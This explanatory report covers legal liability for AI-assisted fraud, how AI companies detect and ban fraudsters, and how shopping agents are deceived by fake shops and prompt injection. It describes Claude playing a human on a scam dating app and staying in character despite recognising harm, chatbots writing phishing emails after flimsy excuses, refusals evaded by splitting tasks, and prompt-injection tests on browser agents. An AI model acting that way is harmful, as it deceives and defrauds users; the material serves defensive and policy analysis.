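Fraud victims themselves can also sue a supplier for aiding and abetting, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. After an Islamic State (ISIS) gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that they had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies in May 2023.

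According to Justia's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a company aids and abets a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it. Courts consider the company's knowledge and its help together, so stronger proof of one can make up for weaker proof of the other. The family of a man killed in an ISIS attack complained mainly that social media platforms had failed to remove ISIS. The platforms knew that ISIS used their services, but they treated it like any other user and had no known link to the attack. The Court found that communication providers have no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they use the service for illegal ends.

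An agent provider would have a harder time with this test. When an agent writes a scam script, chooses whom to call and holds the conversation, it gives substantial help to a particular fraud, so a court might accept weaker proof of knowledge. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that courts could treat banks more strictly than social networks because banks know more about their customers. An agent provider with a transcript of every task may know even more than a bank. The provider could reply that its software helps every user in the same way, much as the platforms' algorithms recommended ISIS videos just as they did cooking videos.

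The ruling also gives companies a reason not to screen too carefully. One point in the platforms' favor was that they did little to screen posts before upload. A company that checked everything in advance and still let a scam through would look more culpable than one that checked nothing.

### Cox v. Sony

Three years later the Court went further in a case against Cox Communications, an internet provider. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and could end in termination. In two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

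On March 25, 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider contributes to infringement only if it intends customers to use its service to infringe, and that knowing about infringement and doing nothing isn't enough. The labels could prove intent only by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use.

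Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but wanted to keep liability for aiding and abetting. They argued that Cox couldn't know who was behind an infringing connection, since a household, a hospital or a student dormitory might share it. An agent provider couldn't as easily claim not to know, because it has the account holder's instructions and a record of what the agent did.

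Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. The majority relied partly on a 1984 case about video recorders, which Sony won as the defendant. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer and can't stop him from misusing it. But Cox could cut off a subscriber, and an agent provider can stop a task halfway through. This difference matters a great deal if liability depends on the ability to prevent harm.

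*Cox* concerned only copyright, and courts have good reasons not to extend it to fraud. Justice Thomas reasoned that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, it usually does so expressly. Congress did authorize the FTC's telemarketing rule to cover people who assist deceptive telemarketing, so *Cox* shouldn't weaken that rule. Victims' lawsuits under state law don't depend on an act of Congress. In trademark cases, the Supreme Court's test still makes a supplier liable if it keeps serving a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing.

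Defendants will probably cite *Cox* anyway. Ochoa expects them to cite it in trademark cases. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann can imagine the ruling coming up in disputes over AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it.

### New laws and bills

Congress could settle the question by statute, but the bills introduced in 2025 differ in approach. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and count financial injury as a harm, so a fraud victim could sue over an unsafe design without proving that the company knew about the fraudster. The RISE Act, introduced in June, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or financial advisers use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. It would do little for companies that sell agents to consumers.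 The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in November, would raise the penalties for criminals who use AI but wouldn't make AI companies liable.

All three bills went to committee. Any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

California has barred companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but a victim must still prove the rest of her case. A broader Texas law, in force since January 1, 2026, bans companies from developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging people to commit crimes. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and a company has a defense if someone else misused its system. The law would cover an agent that its provider built for fraud, but probably not an ordinary agent that a fraudster signed up for.

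The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that an executive order on national AI policy, issued on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and most fraud victims would rely on general negligence and deception laws that weren't written for AI.

### What does a provider know if only software reads the messages?

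A user might have his agent contact several hundred retirees while posing as their bank. The provider's model processes his instructions and writes every message, but no employee of the provider sees any of it. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. They haven't settled whether to treat it as also knowing what its software has processed.

If everything that passed through the model counted as the provider's knowledge, the provider would know about every fraud its agents carried out, and its liability would be close to strict. Counting only what employees read would let a provider protect itself by employing no reviewers.

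The Rytr case shows how far the second view can go. Rytr's database recorded the subscriber's 83,000 reviews, but the FTC decided in 2025 that such records didn't establish knowledge, because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew anyone had published the reviews. An agent provider would find this defense harder to use. Rytr's customers copied a draft and posted it elsewhere, whereas an agent sends the message itself, so the provider's records show that it reached a victim.

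To decide whether a provider knew about fraud, a court could instead start with the alerts from the provider's fraud detection system. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to fraudsters, and its software flags 90 percent of the fraudsters and 1 percent of the honest users. There would be 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one flagged account in twelve would be fraudulent. An alert is a good reason to investigate an account, but it doesn't prove that the provider knew of fraud.

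If an employee can check an account for $5, checking all 10,890 would cost about $54,000. A provider that skips the checks saves that money and never learns which 900 accounts are fraudulent. It would have a decent defense under the Supreme Court's definition of willful blindness, since it never believed that any particular account was probably fraudulent. Under a "reason to know" test, a court would ask whether a careful company would have checked the accounts. If each fraudster takes even $1,000, victims would lose $900,000 in total, so a careful company clearly would have checked.

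The table estimates how a court would treat the provider in the retirees' case. The last column assumes that courts extend *Cox* to fraud, which they may well not do.

| What happened at the provider | "Knows or consciously avoids knowing" | "Knows or has reason to know" | *Cox* test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the messages and nothing raised an alert | Probably not liable | Depends on whether a careful provider would have noticed | Not liable |
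| Software flagged the account, but nobody checked it | Uncertain | Probably liable | Not liable |
| The retirees' bank sent the provider a transcript, and the provider kept serving the user | Probably liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| The provider advertised the agent as a way to impersonate banks | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The standard in the first column gives providers an incentive not to look for fraud, at least up to a point. If a provider builds a detection system, it creates evidence against itself each time it fails to act on an alert. Deliberately switching off a working system would look like conscious avoidance, but never building one might not. A provider may also have an honest reason to keep few records, such as a promise to delete business customers' data, and a court would struggle to distinguish that from a wish to stay ignorant.

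An outside report reduces this problem because, as First Data and XCast found, a provider can't claim that nobody told it once a bank has sent it a transcript. But the first victims have usually lost their money by the time anyone sends a report, and their bank may not know which company's agent made the call.

The "reason to know" test gives providers a better incentive, because a provider can't escape liability by failing to look. But nobody yet knows what a careful agent provider would notice, and a provider that fears a jury will judge it in hindsight may close accounts at the first alert. In the example above, that would cut off 9,990 honest users to stop 900 fraudsters. A regulator could avoid both problems by specifying which checks a provider must make and penalizing it for skipping them, regardless of what it knew. The FCC does this with carriers that ignore traceback requests.

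## How AI companies detect and ban fraudulent users

American law gives an AI company little reason to look for fraud, since a company that never looks may never know enough to be liable. Even so, the largest companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models) search for people who misuse their services, close their accounts and publish some of what they find. Because the companies choose which cases to publish, their reports are better evidence of what a provider can notice than of how much fraud there is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse.

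### A network of fake dating apps

Anthropic's main fraud case involves a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were Claude under an invented name. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas and about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. Users had a quota of messages and paid to refill it, so the studio earned more the longer it kept them talking.

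The studio instructed Claude never to admit it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. It also hired people to make video calls and follow users on social media to convince them the app was authentic. Models from other companies suggested replies for these workers and produced profile pictures.

Very little of this looked like fraud within a single conversation. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed that a user was paying in the belief that the other person was real. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

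Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the studio. Most of the studio's accounts came through networks that resell access to Claude in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the company often catches such accounts with general checks for account abuse. It may therefore have detected the studio from how it bought access rather than from what it did to its users. Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees. It sent Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded app-store review and told the other AI companies how the studio had used their models.

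### Scam networks in Cambodia

OpenAI found a different operation after WhatsApp gave it a lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages to targets and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. Some members posed as romantic partners, others as investment experts or as police officers collecting fines. OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to keep the group from returning, and shared evidence with other companies and the relevant authorities. It couldn't establish the losses because it had only the scammers' messages. The messages mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars and suggested that the network had contacted hundreds of people.

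Some of the people typing the messages may have been victims too. Conversations in the network mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and escape attempts. If OpenAI had demanded identity documents from these accounts, it might have recorded the names of trafficked workers without learning anything about their bosses.

An earlier Cambodian scheme, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait", came closer to using an agent. Advertisements for a fake dating service led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where automated replies and staff using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thinks the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer that had connected its own software to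 OpenAI's models. At least one user had given his occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice, though most fraudsters presumably don't identify themselves so openly.

Neither company mentions warning the people these schemes targeted. A provider whose model only translates a message may not know who will receive it, but one whose agent makes the phone call has the victim's number and could use it to warn them.

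### What the companies look for

Google disables malicious accounts and limits misuse of its Gemini models with protections built into the models and with classifiers, programs that sort requests as acceptable or suspicious. Anthropic also has systems that check accounts for irregular activity, such as signs that someone is reselling access.

Microsoft also runs email and cloud services, so it sees fraud outside its AI products. Between April 2024 and April 2025, it blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour and $4 billion in attempted fraud, according to its *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025). These totals make the effect of the blocking look larger than it was, because one program can attempt thousands of sign-ups and some of the $4 billion in fraud would have failed anyway.

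Microsoft has also shut down RedVDS, a service that supplied virtual machines to scammers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft shuts down RedVDS cybercrime subscription service* reports that in a single month more than 2,600 of these machines sent Microsoft's customers an average of one million phishing messages a day. Criminals often combined the service with AI tools that chose targets and wrote convincing email threads, and shutting down the machines stops those messages regardless of which company's model wrote them.

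Much of this work also protects the companies themselves. Fake accounts use computing power that nobody has honestly paid for, and resellers let competitors copy a model's abilities. These defenses are least likely to catch a fraudster who pays with his own card and sends a modest number of messages, because he costs the provider nothing.

### Who has to show identification

In March 2025, Consumer Reports tested six companies that sell voice cloning. At four of them, its researchers could clone a voice from a public recording and only had to tick a box confirming that they had the right to do so. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made this harder by asking for a recording made for the purpose.

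General AI companies have since begun to check some users' identities. OpenAI announced government ID checks in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Anthropic followed a year later with checks on some free and paid consumer accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The table draws on OpenAI's user guide *API Organization Verification*, Anthropic's user guide *Identity verification on Claude*, and Anthropic's misuse report.

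| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the company asks | Before a customer uses certain products, models or programs | When a user tries certain capabilities, during routine checks, or after signs of abuse |
| What a person shows | A physical government ID and sometimes a selfie | The same |
| What a business shows | Its legal name, address and official documents, and sometimes a tax or registration number | Its legal name, address and registration number, plus a person's ID |
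| What happens after a failed check | The customer keeps existing access but doesn't get the new feature | The user can retry, then ask for help; Anthropic bans suspected abusers who don't verify |

OpenAI requires advertisers to verify only their business, not a person. Its strictest rule, which concerns hacking, has since September 1, 2026 required customers in its Trusted Access for Cyber program to log in with a physical security key to use its most advanced cybersecurity models. That is sensible if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but a romance scammer mostly needs translation and help keeping up long conversations. He can get both from an ordinary account and may never face a check. Stricter checks for heavy users, like those the FCC has proposed for phone carriers, would work better against fraud.

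Both companies prohibit fraud. Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban users who break its rules, and banned users can appeal. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic, which can look at them when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on them. It decides how long Persona keeps them, but its guide doesn't specify the period.

### Do the models refuse?

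A model can also stop a scam by refusing to help. In 2025, Reuters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested whether six leading chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots often refused at first but usually complied when given a flimsy excuse. The team sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent of the volunteers clicked on a link. The test didn't include emails written by human scammers for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made the emails more persuasive.

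*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in romance scams. Volunteers chatted with both for a week, without knowing which was which, and then received a request from each. They complied with 46 percent of the agent's requests and 18 percent of the humans'. The study was small and the request was harmless, so the gap could be quite different when a scammer asks for someone's savings. The researchers also ran romance-scam conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them.

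Companies have replaced the models in both experiments, so the refusal rates may no longer hold. Anthropic's 2026 report has more recent evidence from a real user, an Iranian who was building fake login pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. It refused less reliably when he split the work into small web-development tasks and spread them over several sessions.

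### What a provider can't see

Fraudsters can evade detection even more effectively by dividing the work among several companies' models. In the dating-app case, Anthropic could see the conversations, while other providers could see the suggested replies or the pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the people OpenAI banned were increasingly using several models for one operation. Sharing evidence helps, and Microsoft (2026) argues that combining signals from email, identity and cloud systems can reveal attacks that nobody would notice in just one. But companies usually share evidence after one of them has recognized the fraud.

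The account holder may not be the person using the model. Anthropic investigated one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters hacking group stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An identity check would have led Anthropic to the company whose key was stolen, and a hasty ban would have punished that company.

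Providers also can't review some conversations. If a scammer pastes a victim's WhatsApp message into ChatGPT, OpenAI can see that message but not the rest of the chat, which WhatsApp encrypts. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no copy of their prompts or answers. Honest companies want these agreements to protect trade secrets and clients' records, but without stored conversations, an investigator can't go back and compare a hundred exchanges that each looked innocent. Anthropic lists abuse of such agreements among the ways that biology researchers linked to foreign states evaded its controls, and a fraudster could do the same.

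Open-weight models are the hardest to police because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the prompts or can close the account. The clearest examples in the companies' reports involve surveillance and a covert political campaign rather than fraud. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban ended his use of Claude for the design work but left the system running. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

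Fraudsters can probably switch more easily than these users did, because a scam doesn't need the best model. The dating-app studio used a small one to suggest its workers' replies. Still, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that attackers are moving to industrial-scale use of AI, and many evidently find commercial services convenient enough to risk a ban. Bans make their work harder, but it's unclear by how much.

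### Ninety-five fraudsters and 10,000 honest people

Fraud alerts are already unreliable when one user in 1,000 is a fraudster, and they are even less reliable when fraudsters are rarer. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 users are fraudsters, and its software catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest users. The software would flag 95 fraudsters and 9,999 honest users. If the provider banned everyone it flagged, more than 99 percent of the bans would be mistakes.

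In general, if a share *f* of users are fraudsters, and the software catches a share *c* of them while wrongly flagging a share *e* of everyone else, the share of alerts that are correct is

*cf ÷ (cf + e(1 − f))*

When *c* is close to 1, about half the alerts are correct if *e* equals *f*. In the example, the error rate *e* would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent, to reach that point. Raising *c* from 95 to 100 percent would add only five correct alerts.

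| Method | Fraudsters flagged | Honest users flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% error rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One test, 0.01% error rate | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| Two independent tests with 1% error rates, both of which must flag the user | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| One test with a 1% error rate, applied only to 200 accounts linked to an outside report, 40 of them fraudulent | 38 | about 2 | 96% |

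The third row shows how a provider might reach a low error rate by combining two imperfect tests, perhaps a message classifier and a check on how the user signed up and paid. The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. For example, a charity worker in Lagos who writes urgent appeals for money over a shared internet connection might fail both.

The last row shows why WhatsApp's lead was so valuable. A much larger share of the accounts the software examines are fraudulent than in the first row, although the software itself is no better. But it misses the other 60 fraudsters, whom nobody has reported.

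Repeating the test makes the problem worse. If a provider ran it every month and each month's mistakes were independent, a test with a 1 percent error rate would flag about 11 percent of honest users at least once a year. With a 0.01 percent error rate, it would flag about 1,200 of every million honest users. In practice, the same unusual users would probably trigger the test repeatedly, so it would flag fewer people, but each of them more often.

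The provider could slow down messages from flagged accounts or ask for identification instead of banning them. But if it asked all 9,999 honest people in the first row for ID and 5 percent couldn't supply it, about 500 would still lose access. A fraudster with a genuine or borrowed passport would pass the ID check.

Honest users also submit text that looks like a scam. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. At that ratio, if a filter refused every request containing a scam message, up to three in four refusals would be mistaken. It would turn away many people when they most need an answer, as they ask whether to send money.

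### Wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes the most useful figures on mistaken bans. They cover every kind of violation, not just fraud.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic also reported the 2025 appeals figures, and its total for accounts banned that year is quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans. Anthropic banned just 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

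Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods in the table, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3 percent to 10.6 percent. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them.

The 42,000 overturned bans are a rough minimum for wrongful bans in the first half of 2026, because some honest users never appeal and Anthropic may wrongly reject others' appeals. If all bans were wrongful at the rate that appealed bans were overturned, the total would be 1.2 million, which is almost certainly too high. Resellers and rival AI companies create accounts by the thousand (Anthropic attributes one group of nearly 5,000 to the Chinese company Alibaba), and they have little reason to appeal when they lose a fake account. The real number could be anywhere between the two.

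A ban can disrupt a user's work. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a subscriber of more than three years describes losing access on July 9, 2026 to an account with more than 15 agents that they relied on for daily work. According to the user, OpenAI rejected the appeal without an explanation. The post gives only the user's version, and OpenAI may have had a good reason. But users can't rebut a reason they don't know, and explaining bans in detail teaches fraudsters what to avoid.

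European users have somewhat more protection because the Digital Services Act's complaint and dispute procedures cover some of these decisions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also says that people oversee the company's automated moderation. Americans mostly depend on whatever appeal a company chooses to offer.

### People who can't or won't pass an ID check

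Both companies accept only physical documents and reject digital driver's licenses and temporary paper ones. Someone waiting for a renewed license to arrive could therefore fail verification, as could anyone whose only current ID is on a phone. OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organization, which stops a fraudster from using one passport to verify many accounts but inconveniences a consultant who runs accounts for several clients.

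Software errors can shut out people who have the right documents. In *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026), an OpenAI customer describes being rejected because the system misread the language of a document. A staff member looked into the problem but couldn't bypass the retry limit, so the customer was left with the older models and couldn't use the newer ones. OpenAI's guide confirms that nobody can manually override a result. This prevents scammers from talking support workers into approving them, but it also means employees can't fix mistakes they can see.

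Other people object to the check itself. When TechRadar reported Anthropic's plans in April 2026, some users worried about what would happen to their data. Persona's process for Claude creates a template of the user's face, according to Gadget Review, and people can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a forum thread about OpenAI's checks, one developer refused to hand over ID for fear of a leak. Another, who had paid for access before learning of the requirement, canceled.

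## When the agent itself is deceived

Identity checks and bans can keep some dishonest users away from agents, but they don't help an honest user whose agent pays a thief. The product has then failed the provider's own customer. If she paid by card, her bank may refund her under the card rules. But if she paid in stablecoins, or the bank decides she authorized the payment, the provider may be the only company left that she can claim against.

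### How scammers mislead an agent

A fake shop deceives an agent much as it deceives a person, by copying a known brand and taking money for goods it will never send. A misleading listing often comes from a real seller who invents awards, customer reviews or scandals involving competitors. In both cases the agent acts on false information about a seller, whereas prompt injection replaces the user's instructions with the attacker's.

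Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Developers train the model to obey the user and treat the page as information, but the model can't always distinguish the two. An attacker can also hide instructions from people while leaving them in the code that the agent reads.

The payment system is unlikely to catch the problem, because it checks whether the agent holds a valid credential, not why the agent is paying. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats to agents that trade and pay, describes this as a failure that spreads from the agent's reasoning into systems whose defenses it bypasses.

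### What the tests found

In *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio describes three scams it tried in 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. In the first, the researchers built a fake Walmart store with an AI website builder, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent refused or left the checkout to the user. In others it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

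Guardio doesn't give the number of runs, so the test shows only that the failure can happen. Guardio also opened the fake store itself, to imitate a user who had followed a misleading advertisement. In that scenario, the user had already made one mistake, and the agent sometimes failed to catch it.

The second scam was an email made to look like it came from the bank Wells Fargo, though it was sent from an unrelated address. The agent listed the email as a task, opened its link to a real phishing page and helped the user fill in the login form. She never saw the suspicious address, and she had extra reason to trust the page because her agent had opened it. In the third scam, hidden text led the agent to click a button that downloaded a file, which was harmless here but which a criminal could have replaced with malware.

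Guardio sells scam protection, so it benefits from alarming results. But the security firm Trail of Bits, which Perplexity hired before launching Comet, also found weaknesses. It used four prompt injection techniques to extract private information from users' Gmail accounts. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by Trail of Bits, attributes these weaknesses to a failure to treat outside content as untrusted. Perplexity has published how it addressed the findings.

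*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a more controlled experiment by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions: fake credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or basic or strong prompt injection. The researchers compared these with honest descriptions and counted how many payments, out of a possible three, the manipulative businesses received.

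| Model behind the customer's agent | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none, whatever the tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Manipulators usually averaged less than one payment |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar, but 1.6 payments under strong prompt injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection often redirected every payment; some of these models also fell for fake credentials and reviews |

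Even the models that resisted manipulation were poor at comparing offers. They chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering later. This would help a fake shop, which can reply immediately because it has no stock to check.

Showing the agents more search results didn't help either. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these agents contacted only a few shops, however many they could see, although a user might expect an agent to protect her by looking at more shops than she would.

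The experiment doesn't measure fraud losses. The customers, businesses and money were simulated, and a restaurant that lied about an award could still serve the meal. Both studies also tested models from 2025 or earlier, which stronger ones have since replaced, so neither Microsoft's nor Guardio's results show how often a current agent would fail.

Even a low failure rate could matter, because attackers can keep trying. If each version of a planted instruction has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 versions works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Unlike a phone scammer, who has to persuade each victim separately, the attacker can then use that version against everyone whose agent runs on the same model, until the provider notices.

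### Which safeguards help?

Asking the user to confirm each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet does, can stop an added charge. It might not have helped much in Guardio's fake Walmart test, though, because a user who believed the store was real would probably have approved the watch. Confirmation also takes time, and someone who approves several orders a day may stop reading them.

A payment token that works for only one purchase limits the loss when an agent buys from a fake shop. A shop that could have charged $5,000 to a card number can take only the $400 for the order, though the user still loses that unless her bank refunds it.

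A reputation check can stop the first payment only if the shop already has a bad reputation. Google Safe Browsing, a widely used list of dangerous sites, was active in Comet but blocked neither the fake Walmart nor the phishing page, which had been online for several days. Guardio recommends that agents also look for web addresses that imitate known brands. A provider could also check the site's age, though a strict version of this check would block honest new shops too.

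Neither Guardio nor Microsoft compared losses with and without these safeguards, so their tests don't measure how much money each safeguard would save. In August 2025, Anthropic published a closer comparison, based on 123 test cases in which it attacked its own browser agent. Prompt injection succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the company's new defenses and 11.2 percent with them. The tests used an early version of the product and didn't measure financial losses.

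### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The case for holding the provider responsible is that it chooses the model and can protect every user with one change. In Microsoft's simulation, an attack that took every payment from some models had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A provider could therefore prevent many losses by choosing a more resistant model, though it may cost more to run.

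Suppose a provider's million users lose a total of $3 million a year to fake shops and planted instructions. A $1 million filter that halved those losses would save $1.5 million, so it would be worth buying. Having users check shops themselves instead would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. If each user spent two minutes a month on it, that would add up to 400,000 hours a year, worth $6 million at $15 an hour, or twice what they lose to the scams.

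The provider can answer that the user decided to delegate and chose which accounts to connect. The user may also have sent the agent to the fake shop herself, or switched off confirmations. Some precautions take her little time. Setting a spending limit once might take a minute, and for a million users that time would be worth about $250,000 at the same rate.

The provider can also point out that the shop's bank let the fraudster accept card payments. The bank can demand identity documents and company records, while the agent sees only a website. The bank's check also protects people who shop without agents. The argument is good when the whole shop is fake, and the card rules already put most of that loss on the shop's bank.

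That argument is weak when an attacker plants instructions in a customer review on an honest shop's website. The shop's bank may have vetted the shop perfectly. The shop could remove the review, but only if it recognized an attack aimed at another company's software. The provider can probably prevent the fraud at the lowest cost, because it can test its agent against such text and limit what the agent may do after reading it.

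The risk of losing customers may not be enough to make providers protect their agents against attacks. Customers can't easily tell which agents resist attacks better, so a provider may gain more from a faster checkout than from a safer one.

### What can the user claim from the provider?

The provider's contract is usually the starting point, and it likely favors the provider. OpenAI's terms, for example, make users responsible for their agents' transactions, and Visa's rules treat the cardholder as the buyer. But many American courts won't enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence, and EU law frees consumers from unfairly one-sided standard terms. A provider that advertises a check on every shop but doesn't carry it out may also have broken its promise.

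To win a negligence claim, the user has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. An audit like the one Trail of Bits carried out could help her if the provider had ignored its findings. But many American courts don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship, such as accountant and client. She could argue that software trusted to spend her money creates a similar relationship, though courts haven't settled that question.

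California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they can still argue about causation and foreseeability. A provider could blame the criminal who planted the text that deceived the agent. It would have more trouble calling the attack unforeseeable, since researchers have published working examples.

JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* links the California law to an argument Air Canada made about its customer service chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger whose relative had died that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount later, but the airline stated on another page of its website that he couldn't. When he sought the difference, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument,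 found that the airline had negligently misled him and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility for its software, but it doesn't settle what happens when the agent itself is deceived. Air Canada gave its customer false information about its own fares, while an agent that buys from a fake shop is passing on someone else's lie. The comparison would be closer if the agent had told its user that it had checked the shop and found it genuine.

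An advantage of product liability is that the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new directive explicitly covers software and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, will apply to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. Under its introductory text, pure economic loss doesn't by itself trigger liability.

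A European whose agent pays €600 to a fake shop therefore cannot recover the money under the directive. She could still sue for breach of contract, because the directive leaves other national and EU claims open. If the agent instead downloads malware that destroys her personal files, as could have happened in Guardio's third test, she could seek the cost of recovering them under the directive. American product liability law has a similar gap. In *Bolger*, the buyer could sue Amazon in strict liability because a battery had injured her, not because she had wasted her money.

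### Should shops be able to refuse agents?

If a shop knew that an agent was buying, it could help protect users by holding an unusual order or asking the account holder to confirm it. Amazon has demanded such openness from Perplexity since before the two went to court, and its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently in Amazon's store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block.

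The injunction Amazon won in March 2026 never took effect, because the courts put it on hold during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit overturned it on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains the reasoning. Federal computer-crime law punishes a person who gains access without permission, but the court considered Comet's agent "a tool, not a person". In its view, the user was the one visiting Amazon, through her own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

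Providers may cite this ruling when an agent is deceived, and argue that if the user visited the shop, she also made the purchase. The court didn't rule that she did, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the agent does. In comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman suggests that courts may now look closely at how much a provider helps its users, and treat it as the responsible party if it does too much. A provider whose agent runs on its own servers and picks the shop itself would be more likely to be treated that way than one whose agent works inside the user's browser.

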